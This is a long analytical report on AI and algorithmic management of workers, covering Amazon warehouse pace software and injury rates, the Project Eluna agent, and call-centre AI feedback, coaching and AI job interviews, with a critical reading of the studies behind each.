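The committee's figures show a similar fall but also when it happened. For every 100 workers, Amazon's warehouses recorded these injuries:

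| Year | Recordable injuries per 100 workers | Speed write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | In force |
| 2020 | 6.59 | Paused from March to October |
| 2021 | 7.64 | In force |
| 2022 | 6.97 | In force |
| 2023 | 6.54 | In force |

Nearly all of the improvement in the injury rate had come by 2020, the year Amazon paused write-ups, and the rate rose by 16% the year after. This fits Soteria's conclusion, but it also fits any other temporary effect of the pandemic. By 2023 the rate was back to its 2020 level with write-ups in force, so pausing them can't be the only way to reduce injuries.

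Faster delivery is a poor test of the argument because parcels can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster. Amazon says it delivers faster because it stores products closer to customers and has removed steps from the journey.

Comparisons with other companies also fail to isolate the software's effect, because Amazon's warehouses differ from others in their robots, products, shift lengths and record-keeping. The committee calculated that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the 2023 average was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers. But Amazon owned 168 of the 255 such warehouses, so that average largely reflects its own injury rate.

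### Project Elderwand's limit on repeated movements

Around 2021, another internal team studied pickers' backs in Project Elderwand. The team estimated that a picker at a robotic site should make no more than 1,690 to 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The upper figure is about 216 an hour. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, and that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every 100 extra items per shift. The second estimate implies a much smaller benefit. Cutting an average shift from 2,398 items to 1,940 removes 458 items, which at 0.9% per 100 would lower the risk by only about 4%. The estimates may differ because they refer to different injuries or starting points, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

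Elderwand proposed letting the software enforce the limit. Amazon's workstations already showed hourly 30-second prompts to stretch or breathe, called Mind & Body Moments. Under the proposal, the screen would also stop assigning items to pickers who were working too fast and tell them to rest. The software would have used the same scan data to slow people down, the reverse of its usual role.

Amazon approved a small trial and says it showed that the intervention was ineffective. A company witness gave the narrower explanation that the program could not enforce the upper limit because of how it sampled people's work. The trial therefore couldn't show whether holding workers to 1,940 picks would protect their backs. The team had warned beforehand that the trial was too small to detect an effect on injuries. Amazon didn't adopt the limit by other means, such as lowering the expected rate. It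 kept the original prompts, which by its own internal assessment had not reduced these injuries.

Amazon's software now also makes picking easier by directing workers to store and pick items between shoulder and mid-thigh height where possible. Amazon reports that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The change doesn't conflict with speed, which may be why it was easier to adopt.

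### Robots and the type of injury

A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, compared injury and productivity figures from January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation at one type of robotic warehouse and weak or no correlation at several other types of site. The team could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it ignored changes over time and how long people had worked there. New workers may be both slower and more prone to injury, which could hide a real link at some sites.

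The independent study *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

Whether total injuries rise depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a traditional warehouse has three of each per 100 workers, robots would cut severe injuries to 1.8 and raise non-severe injuries to 5.3, so the total would rise from 6 to 7.1.

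The robots carry shelves to the pickers, who no longer walk long distances or lift as much. But the pickers stand in one place and repeat the same movement, and the next shelf often arrives as soon as they finish. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* describes online posts in which workers at robotic sites said the job was less exhausting but that they had to meet higher pick rates, in some cases two to three times higher. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace.

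This is the best outside evidence that pace matters, though it measures the combined effect of robots and pace-setting software. A firm could install the robots and keep the expected rate low. How an injury is classified also depends partly on the employer. The researchers counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, so an injured worker whom Amazon moves to light duty counts as non-severe. More light-duty jobs at robotic sites could explain some of the shift. Amazon's own figures follow a similar pattern. Injuries that kept someone off work for a day or more fell 75% from 2019 to 2023, while all recordable injuries fell 28%.

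Washington State issued Amazon four citations for unsafe conditions in 2021 and 2022, including one that accused the company of wilfully putting workers at risk. After weeks of testimony, a judge vacated them in 2024, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. An appeal board upheld the decision, and the state then said it planned to appeal again. The ruling means that a neutral party heard both sides' experts and was not convinced by the state's case. Amazon treats it as a refutation of the claim that its pace causes injuries, but the judge found only that the state had not met its burden of proof.

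### Turnover

The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce had turned over at about 150% a year even before the pandemic. That rate is possible even if many workers stay longer than eight months. A warehouse with 1,000 jobs could lose 1,500 people in a year if long-serving staff held 700 of the jobs and the other 300 changed hands five times each.

The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, found that turnover among warehouse workers in California rose sharply in counties where Amazon had opened fulfilment centres. The timing suggests that Amazon was responsible, but it can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of seasonal hiring, night shifts, heavy physical work and a new competitor for staff. The county figures also combine Amazon's workers with those of other employers, who may have started to lose people to Amazon.

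If Amazon is right that very few workers lose their jobs for being slow, any effect of the software on turnover would have to come mostly from people quitting. This is plausible, because several workers said they were afraid to take toilet breaks or took notes to defend themselves against a later warning. But no public figures separate quits from dismissals by cause. The 2020 pause doesn't show whether the software makes people quit either, because fear of infection, school closures and unlimited leave all affected who stayed.

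### Quota laws

California and New York have responded with laws on warehouse quotas. California's, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell warehouse workers in writing what quotas they must meet and what happens if they don't. It also bans quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York enacted a similar law in December 2022. Neither law sets the kind of hourly cap on items that Elderwand would have set. They also don't decide whether a machine may dismiss someone, which is a matter for separate laws on automated decisions.

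These laws depend on what counts as a quota. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million after the state's labour commissioner found that it had not given workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it didn't have to, because it had no fixed quotas and evaluated workers against their peers. The difference is small for workers. A picker who will be written up for finishing in the bottom 5% has a target, but nobody can write it down in advance because it depends on how fast everyone else works that week. A law that requires employers to disclose quotas therefore works poorly for a ranking system unless it also requires them to disclose the ranking.

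### Project Eluna, an AI agent for warehouse managers

Amazon's newest warehouse system, Project Eluna, advises managers and works through their procedures. Amazon announced it in October 2025 as an AI agent that reads live and past data from a building, anticipates bottlenecks and recommends what to do. The company planned to pilot it at a Tennessee fulfilment centre over the holiday season. The agent would help assign work by answering managers' questions about where to move people to avoid a bottleneck, but a person would still make the decision.

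By July 2026 Amazon was using the system for two jobs. Liu, Sreekar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eluna* that it follows each written procedure as a decision graph, a map of checks and actions in which the result of each check determines the next step. A separate AI agent drafts these maps from existing documents and interviews with experts, whose feedback guides corrections. A main agent sees an outline of the relevant part of the map and sends other agents to do individual checks. Each agent gets full instructions only for its current step, because language models make more mistakes when they handle an entire procedure at once.

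The agent's first job is to find out why a conveyor station has slowed down, which can involve a map of 63 steps. At one warehouse it handled about 8,000 slowdown triggers and produced 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Early feedback put the speed-up in resolving problems at 300%, but this is only the company's own before-and-after comparison. The few remaining errors came mostly from gaps in the written procedures and bad data, not from the agent's reasoning.

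The second job is handling requests to check stock, for instance because items are damaged or recalled. About a fifth of these tickets used to need a person at a desk for roughly six minutes each. The agent takes a median of 187 seconds, and experts judged 94.4% of its handling correct. It reads the request, checks the rules and submits an order to pick the items, which a worker then inspects. The agent therefore has a small amount of managerial authority, because it gives a worker a task that no human manager assigned. About 3% of its decisions to go ahead were wrong, and each of those can waste a worker's time.

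Neither account describes Eluna setting rates, scoring workers or disciplining them. It probably could, since ranking pickers by speed is far simpler than diagnosing a conveyor. The current system leaves it to managers to excuse idle time. Eluna already reads conveyor data, so it could check whether a belt had stopped during a packer's idle minutes and excuse that time before anyone asked for an explanation. It could also use the data to find idle minutes that managers now let pass.

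## Call centres, where AI scores calls and coaches staff

Unlike warehouse picking, call-centre work consists of conversations, and the length of a call shows little about how well the worker handled it. Supervisors therefore continued to judge calls and coach staff long after software began assigning the calls. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) traces automatic call distribution to a first wave of digital technology in the 1990s and 2000s. Software can now also transcribe and score every call. In the three strongest field studies, AI feedback or suggested replies improved the main measure of performance by about 10% to 15%, but none of the systems could discipline or dismiss anyone.

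### Coaching from a handful of calls

In a call centre without AI, a supervisor or specialist reviewer listens to a few recorded calls, scores them against a standard list of questions and discusses the results with the worker. Companies typically check under 5% of calls this way, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). The share was much lower at the large European financial company studied in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025). Workers there took nearly 200 calls a month, and trainers picked three calls per worker from roughly a month's work, so they heard about 1.5%.

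If a worker gives customers wrong information in one call out of ten, a trainer who reviews three random calls has only about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of hearing one of those calls. Trainers also sometimes picked calls by length and skipped ones they considered irrelevant, so the selection wasn't always random. Trainers and workers both told the researchers that the chosen calls were unrepresentative, and they sometimes disagreed with each other over them.

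The coaching that follows can also be vague. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied technical support by online chat at an American business-software company, where managers met each worker once a week. The managers were often short of time, and some lacked training, so they tended to point out a weak number, such as a long handling time, without explaining how to improve it.

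Poor coaching is expensive in an industry that always has many beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of call-centre workers leave each year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States. At those rates, turnover would cost a centre with 100 workers $600,000 to $1.2 million a year.

### How software scores a call

Speech recognition first turns the recording into text. Simpler systems then attach labels that the company has defined, such as the topic of the call or whether the worker used filler words. Large language models can answer the questions on a reviewer's form, such as whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern, and write coaching notes. Either kind can cover every call instead of a sample, but the scores can still be wrong.

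Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed a detail that shouldn't affect the score, such as the worker's name, and found that the model's yes-or-no answers reversed in 5.4% to 13.0% of cases, depending on the model. On a form with 20 questions, that would be one to three changed answers per call. Showing the model a worker's past performance caused the most reversals, in up to 16.4% of cases. Larger models did better, but instructing the models to be fair helped only a little. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which develops software for call centres, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

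Human reviewers are inconsistent too, so these rates don't show that AI scores are worse. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over 200 calls, which makes the monthly average far more reliable than a score based on three. But a model that marks a worker down because of her name or past scores can do so on every call. An AI agent that managed the same people for months would normally have their past scores on file, so a firm might have to hide those scores while the agent scored new calls.

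### Debt collectors and the label on their feedback

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of AI-written feedback from the effect of telling employees that an AI wrote it. They ran a field experiment at a large Asian financial company, in a call centre that collects overdue loan payments. The company randomly divided 265 recently hired collectors into four groups for a month. Every day, each collector received an email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. An AI system wrote the feedback for two of the groups, and experienced managers wrote it for the other two. In each pair, the company told one group that the AI had written the feedback and the other that a manager had, so about half of the collectors were misinformed. The managers didn't know whether their feedback would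 be attributed to the AI, so the attribution couldn't affect their effort.

Each collector made 100 calls a day from a random list of borrowers. The AI reviewed five of these calls, the same number as a manager. The table shows the average amount that collectors in each group brought in per day, in local currency. The average in the previous month was about 9,541, or $1,360.

| | Told that a manager wrote it | Told that the AI wrote it |
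|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |
| Manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |

AI-written feedback raised collections by 12.9% on average, whether staff were told it came from AI or from a human. Labelling feedback as AI-written lowered collections by 5.4%, whether AI or a human had written it. A company that openly replaced its human reviewers with the AI would raise collections from 10,489 to 11,212, or 6.9%. The gain would be 13.3% if the company falsely told staff that humans had written the feedback, so disclosure would roughly halve it.

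The AI did better than the managers with the same number of calls, so its advantage in this experiment came from reading calls more closely, not from covering more of them. Its emails listed about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for each one. By the fourth week, collectors with AI feedback had stopped making 14 to 18 of the mistakes found in the first week, while those with managers' feedback had stopped making five or six. Part of this difference arises because a reviewer who finds more mistakes at the start can also see more of them disappear. This doesn't affect the comparison of money collected, which was also higher with AI feedback.

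In a survey after the experiment, collectors who believed that AI had written their feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. They were wrong to doubt the feedback's quality. Tong and colleagues also treat the worry about jobs as a bias, because the company intended the system to help staff, not replace them. But they cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing workers with AI, so the worry was reasonable.

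The disclosure effect was positive at Alibaba's warehouse, probably because AI performed a different managerial function there. A person who reviews calls has less scope for favouritism than one who hands out pick lists, and an AI that studies how staff talk to borrowers could be learning to do that work itself. The size and even the direction of a disclosure effect may therefore differ between functions.

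The AI label did the most harm among newer staff. It cut daily collections by about 766 for collectors with less than two months at the company and by about 826 for those with two to three months. Among those with four months or more, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because established workers have coworkers to support them and feel safer in their jobs. They recommend that firms consider giving AI feedback to experienced staff and human feedback to beginners.

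This is weak support for such a policy. Nobody in the experiment had been at the company for more than seven months, and each of the four tenure groups had only about 65 people. The effect for the second group could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. The policy would also deprive beginners of the better feedback, since by the company's figures, new collectors who knew their feedback came from AI still brought in more than those who got feedback from a manager.

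The experiment also lasted only a month, and no collector left during it, so it can't show any effect on turnover. It took place before mid-2020 with collectors aged 18 to 22. Workers now have much more experience of AI, which could make them trust its feedback more or fear for their jobs more. The precision of the results also calls for some caution, because the researchers' statistical model explains 96% of the differences in collections between workers, an unusually close fit for work that depends on whether borrowers pay. A confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from releasing the full data, so others can't easily check why the fit is so close.

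### Trainers with data on every call

A firm can also give the AI's analysis to a human coach, who decides what to pass on. Fouarge and colleagues studied this arrangement at the company where trainers used to pick three calls. Each of its five teams had its own trainer. In May 2023, the trainers of two teams began to receive software reports on all of their workers' calls. The trainers of two more teams got the reports in July, and the fifth got them only after the study. Coaching sessions still lasted 30 to 60 minutes and took place about every two weeks, so the study compares this arrangement with the same kind of human coaching based on less information.

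Average handling time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%, from 636 seconds. It fell by 17% for workers with up to four months at the company and by 7% for the rest. Much of the newer workers' gain came from putting customers on hold less often or for less time while they looked for an answer. Experienced workers spoke more concisely, with fewer filler words. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, although this is uncertain because customers rated only about 7% of calls. Workers didn't take more calls on average, since they only answered customers who rang, but shorter calls left them more time for emails and paperwork.

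This rollout is weaker evidence than the debt-collection experiment. Each team had only one trainer, so if a trainer improved that summer, it would look like an effect of the software. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if the 147 workers were independent, but there were only five teams, so the true uncertainty is larger. Many workers in the comparison group were veterans who no longer took part in the standard training, and adjusting for experience cut the estimate from 92 seconds to 60. However, the gain remained when the researchers compared the first two teams only with those still waiting for their turn.

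The software was simple. It sorted calls into categories the company had chosen and didn't generate text. An AI agent could do the same analysis and also discuss it with the worker, but it is unclear whether workers would accept that discussion as readily from an AI as from a human trainer. Some workers saw the software's charts during training and welcomed them, but a trainer they knew presented the charts. The study had no group that received the same coaching without knowing about the AI, so it can't measure the effect of telling workers about it.

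### Suggested replies during the conversation

The tool in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study follows customer chats as they happen, suggesting replies to the worker and linking to relevant technical documents. Its developers built it on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. It therefore passes on habits that good workers may never have put into words, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution.

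The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each worker needed a three-hour training session, and only two people could teach it, so members of the same team got access at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January. The data cover 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 used the tool.

Workers with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, and those who never had it resolved 1.7. This gap exaggerates the tool's effect, because the workers who got it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour. By comparing changes over time and adjusting for the month and the worker's experience, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.30 issues an hour, or 15%. Managers chose who got access and when, which could still bias this estimate. However, the researchers found gains in speed of about the same size when they based the estimate on when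 the first person in each team or office got the tool.

The tool made little difference to average quality. The share of issues resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between workers:

- Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain.
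- The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly, and the quality of their work fell slightly.
- Workers who had the tool from the start did as well after two months as others did after more than six.

A randomised trial of a comparable tool in Alibaba's customer service produced a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the tool improved ratings for weaker workers and lowered quality among the best, and that the weakest fifth followed 39% of its suggestions, compared with 18% for the strongest. The best workers' quality may have fallen because accepting an adequate reply is easier than writing a better one. A firm could reduce this loss by showing them fewer suggestions. It also has a reason to keep them writing their own replies, since later versions of the tool learn from their chats.

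Workers seem to have learned from the AI's suggestions as well as copied them. When the American company's tool failed, they still finished chats faster than they had before they first used it. This advantage grew with months of use and appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

The tool therefore does part of a supervisor's coaching. In some ways it does this better than a weekly meeting, because its advice is specific and arrives when the worker needs it. But it has no managerial authority. Only the worker sees the suggestions and decides whether to use them, edit them or write something else. Workers followed 38% of them on average. If the company began to score workers on how many suggestions they accepted, the suggestions would become something close to orders, enforced by a human manager.

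The tool also seems to have reduced attrition. Among workers with less than six months at the company, it was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points from a baseline of 25%. This result is less certain than the one on productivity. A worker leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person with and without the tool, and managers may have given access to people they expected to stay.

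Customers were also politer to workers who had the tool, which may be one reason why fewer of them left. Pay might be another, since bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and faster work probably meant more money. In interviews, managers warned that the higher pay might not last, because companies commonly raise targets when too many workers meet them. Amazon's expected rates can rise in the same way.

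### Stress, gaming and the use of scores

Evidence that AI in call centres harms workers is thinner than evidence that it raises output, partly because researchers have run fewer experiments on harm. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales workers, who worked with or without an AI chatbot. Lower-skilled workers reported stress and lower morale, while higher-skilled ones reported more motivation and satisfaction. The experiment had few workers, and the chatbot shared their work rather than scoring it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the customer-support findings, in which weaker workers' output rose most, because a tool can raise someone's output and also make the job worse.

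Monitoring may also fail to raise output. Scientific American reports on a meta-analysis, a study pooling earlier results, that found no correlation between the level of workplace monitoring and performance. Monitoring did tend to increase stress. Ravid, one of the researchers, said employees find workarounds, such as occasionally tapping a keyboard while reading a book. The meta-analysis covered all kinds of monitoring, much of which gives workers no useful advice, whereas the call-centre systems that raised output all gave advice.

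Workers could game a conversation score too. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether language models give higher scores for stronger expressions of sympathy when the worker solves the problem equally well. If a model does, workers can raise their scores by apologising more, without benefiting customers. Firms can detect this by checking scores against outcomes that are harder to fake, such as whether the customer calls back about the same problem. In the debt-collection experiment, the main outcome was money received, so collectors couldn't have improved it just by pleasing the AI.

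Employers also differ in what they use the scores for. According to Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, some used AI call assessments only for coaching, and workers could adopt the suggestions that made sense to them. Others fed the assessments directly into performance evaluations, which often left out the context of a call. For instance, a worker might get a low score for a long, tense call with a grieving customer and have no chance to explain. The same software can be used either way, but its mistakes affect pay and careers when the scores feed into evaluations.

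A trade-press account by Outsource Accelerator fits this distinction. In 2024, a European telecom company introduced real-time emotion scoring of calls and automated coaching. Productivity improved, but sick leave and attrition surged. The company then made the AI's prompts optional, used its analysis only for coaching and added compulsory recovery breaks, and attrition stabilised within two quarters. The account doesn't name the company or give figures, and because the company made all three changes at once, it is impossible to know which one helped. This is an anecdote, but attrition initially rose there, whereas it fell at the American company, where the prompts were optional from the start.

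Research on unions provides somewhat better evidence. *Collective Voice and Worker Well‐being* combines survey data from 1,894 people with interviews in American call centres. It finds that unions can reduce emotional exhaustion by securing fair monitoring that is aimed at developing workers' skills, though a survey like this can't fully separate the effect of monitoring from other differences between workplaces. Some union contracts also restrict managers from using performance data to discipline workers, according to the DeGroote School of Business. Such a clause prevents even a highly capable coaching system from gaining authority over workers.

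In 34 interviews for *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026), British and Greek telecom call-centre workers attributed their concerns mainly to management culture and business models rather than to the technology. If they are right, replacing the software with a more capable AI agent would not in itself reduce their stress, and an agent that applied the same targets more consistently could increase it.

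### What happens to the supervisors

AI could let one reviewer cover many more workers. In the debt-collection experiment, each manager reviewed 110 of the 2,200 calls that about 22 collectors made each day. Checking every call by hand would have taken 20 managers. The AI could have checked them all, so a firm that used it for reviewing could employ far fewer reviewers. But these managers were specialists in the quality-control department, and their only task in the experiment was giving feedback. Human Resources still decided on promotions, demotions and dismissals, so the AI took over only one management function.

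None of the three main studies reports a wider span of control or less time spent on coaching. In the study by Fouarge and colleagues, the company kept its trainers and the structure of their sessions. The software improved what the trainers knew, and the benefit was shorter calls.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide indirect evidence that supervisors may have less to do when workers use the tool. Before the tool, customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and this share fell by almost a quarter. The number of requests per supervisor would fall by less, because workers with the tool also handle more chats. Without the tool, twenty workers on an eight-hour shift would handle about 384 chats, with 23 requests for a manager. With it, they would handle about 443 chats, with 20 requests. The researchers counted only requests and had no data on how often a manager stepped in.

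The tool could also reduce the number of supervisors by reducing the number of staff they supervise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. If it cut staff accordingly and kept teams the same size, it would need about 12% fewer supervisors, even though the AI had taken none of their authority. If better service led more customers to ask for help, the company might instead need as many people as before.

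*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 647 Alibaba customer-service workers over 17 days in August 2024. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent as it handled eligible chats, and handled the rest themselves. Service became faster, with no significant change in overall quality. Alibaba paid the workers for eligible chats whether they or the agent handled them, so they had little financial reason to resist the agent. The company began extending the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

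## Call centres, where AI interviews and helps choose new staff

Call centres hire constantly because so many workers leave, and software now does part of the hiring. In one large experiment, applicants interviewed by an AI agent over the phone were 17% more likely to be in the job a month after starting than applicants interviewed by a person. An earlier study found that workers stayed about 25% longer when managers could see an algorithm's rating of each applicant. People made the final hiring decision in both studies.

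### The interview experiment in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let applicants in the third group of 13,396 choose between the two.

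The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work, career goals and past jobs. Both could ask follow-up questions. The AI combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, then decided whether to offer a job. In the human group, the same recruiter had conducted the interview. The client companies always needed more people, so recruiters judged applicants against a minimum standard rather than against each other.

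In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse than theirs, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people it interviewed would stay.

### More hires, but the same turnover

The table converts the results for the AI and human groups to a common base of 10,000 applicants.

| Per 10,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
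| Received an offer | 870 | 973 | 12% |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 | 17% |

The groups were large and randomly assigned, so chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. About 82% of the people who started the job were still there a month later, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them, so the last row does not show a fall in turnover. The AI's advantage came earlier, because more applicants received offers and a larger share of those who accepted went on to start (73% against 69%).

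The equal turnover suggests that recruiters did not simply become more lenient, because the extra hires would then probably have been worse and left sooner. Per 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to 99 more people starting the job and 80 more still in it after a month, which is about the usual retention rate. To have 100 workers still in the job after a month, an employer would need about 2,170 applicants with human interviewers and 1,850 with the AI.

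A month is a short time, and the study could have missed a true difference in turnover of up to about three percentage points. In *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (Chicago Booth Review, November 2026), Jabarian said that the gain in retention lasted up to four months. If that gain is also measured across all applicants, it doesn't show lower turnover among the people hired either.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

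Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, attribute the gain to what they call controlled variance. Suppose two equally good applicants speak to different recruiters. One recruiter is fresh and covers ten topics, while the other is at the end of a shift and covers five. The second applicant will look weaker because of the interviewer. An AI that covers the same topics each time removes some of this noise, and it can still follow up on what each applicant says.

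Transcripts from the experiment support part of this account. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, and the recruiters covered 5.5. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten topics or more, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Jabarian and Henkel also looked at which features of the human interviews predicted an offer. Applicants were more likely to get an offer when there was more back-and-forth with the interviewer, for example, and less likely when they asked a lot of questions. The AI's interviews had more back-and-forth and fewer questions from applicants.

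However, the experiment randomised the interviewer, not the number of topics or the style of conversation, so these patterns can't prove the mechanism. After the researchers adjusted for test scores and other differences between applications, the number of topics no longer predicted offers, but having a complete interview still did.

The recruiters' behaviour also fits the theory badly. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview, but by only about 7 points after an AI interview. Recruiters also gave more weight to the English test when the AI had done the interview. If the AI's interviews contained better information, recruiters should have relied on them more. Perhaps they distrusted conversations they had not taken part in.

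Another possible explanation is that human recruiters cut off some applicants who might otherwise have received an offer. They ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, while the AI did so in about 7%.

The gain may also have come partly from separating interviewing from judging. A recruiter may score someone harshly after an awkward interview, while a colleague who reads the transcript might not. A company could get this benefit by having one person interview and another decide. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so it can't show how much of the gain required an AI.

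About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed. The overall results include these interviews, so a more reliable agent might do better. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment, but he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis.

A second experiment suggests that the benefit isn't limited to call centres. In *Better Together* (2025), about 37,000 people applied for jobs as junior software developers. Those who came through a process with an AI interview passed the final interview, with a human, about 20 percentage points more often than those who came through a process without one.

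### What applicants thought of the AI

When PSG let applicants choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, because the AI could interview them at any hour, including straight after the invitation. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because the AI itself phoned applicants who didn't respond to the invitation, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. The 78% therefore shows that most people applying for these jobs accept an AI interviewer, but not that they prefer talking to one.

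Applicants who already have a job and can be choosier may react in the opposite way, as Cawley (2026) describes in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*.

Applicants who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a human. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used this pattern to model what would happen if employers treated the choice as information about the applicant. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, employers and strong applicants would gain, while weak applicants would do worse than if the employer assigned interviewers at random. In the simulations, combining human and AI screening produced the best results overall.

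Applicants in the AI and human groups were about equally willing to recommend PSG to a friend, although applicants found the AI less natural to talk to. About 3.3% of the AI group felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of the human group. The human group's figure comes from only about 20 complaints, and only 14% of the people invited to take the survey completed it. The result also concerns only the interview. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the survey can't show whether those decisions became fairer.

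### Time and cost

The AI interviewed people sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. The median time from first contact to an offer was 6.7 days with an AI interview and 2.6 days with a human one. Recruiters already knew the applicants they had interviewed themselves, but they had to review the AI's interviews from scratch. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human.

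Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that, at low wages like those in the Philippines, a human interview costs about $2.48 and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier, so the AI might not save money. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs about $6.37, the savings would cover a $10,000 set-up fee after roughly 2,000 to 3,000 interviews. The estimate leaves out the extra time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct. That review is now the slowest step that PSG controls, which gives employers a reason to automate it too.

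### Test scores and the managers who ignored them

Employers used algorithms to judge applicants well before AI could hold a conversation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a job test at 15 firms whose workers did simple, repetitive service work. The researchers could not name the job, but compared it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Applicants answered online questions about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and how they would handle situations at work. The test's supplier had built a prediction model from past workers' answers and later performance, and this model rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they wanted.

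The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers estimate its effect. They mostly compared it with the same kind of manager working from CVs and interviews alone. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, and the share who lasted at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. This gain is valuable because the typical worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. The firms didn't choose the order of locations at random, but the estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed for different trends at each location.

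Hoffman and colleagues then looked at overrides, which they call exceptions. A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow hire passed over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Two yellow hires would have passed over three greens each, making six exceptions, so the rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

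Managers might override the test because they know something it could not capture, such as an impression from the interview, or because they are biased or wrong. If such knowledge were the main reason, managers who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Instead, workers stayed about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

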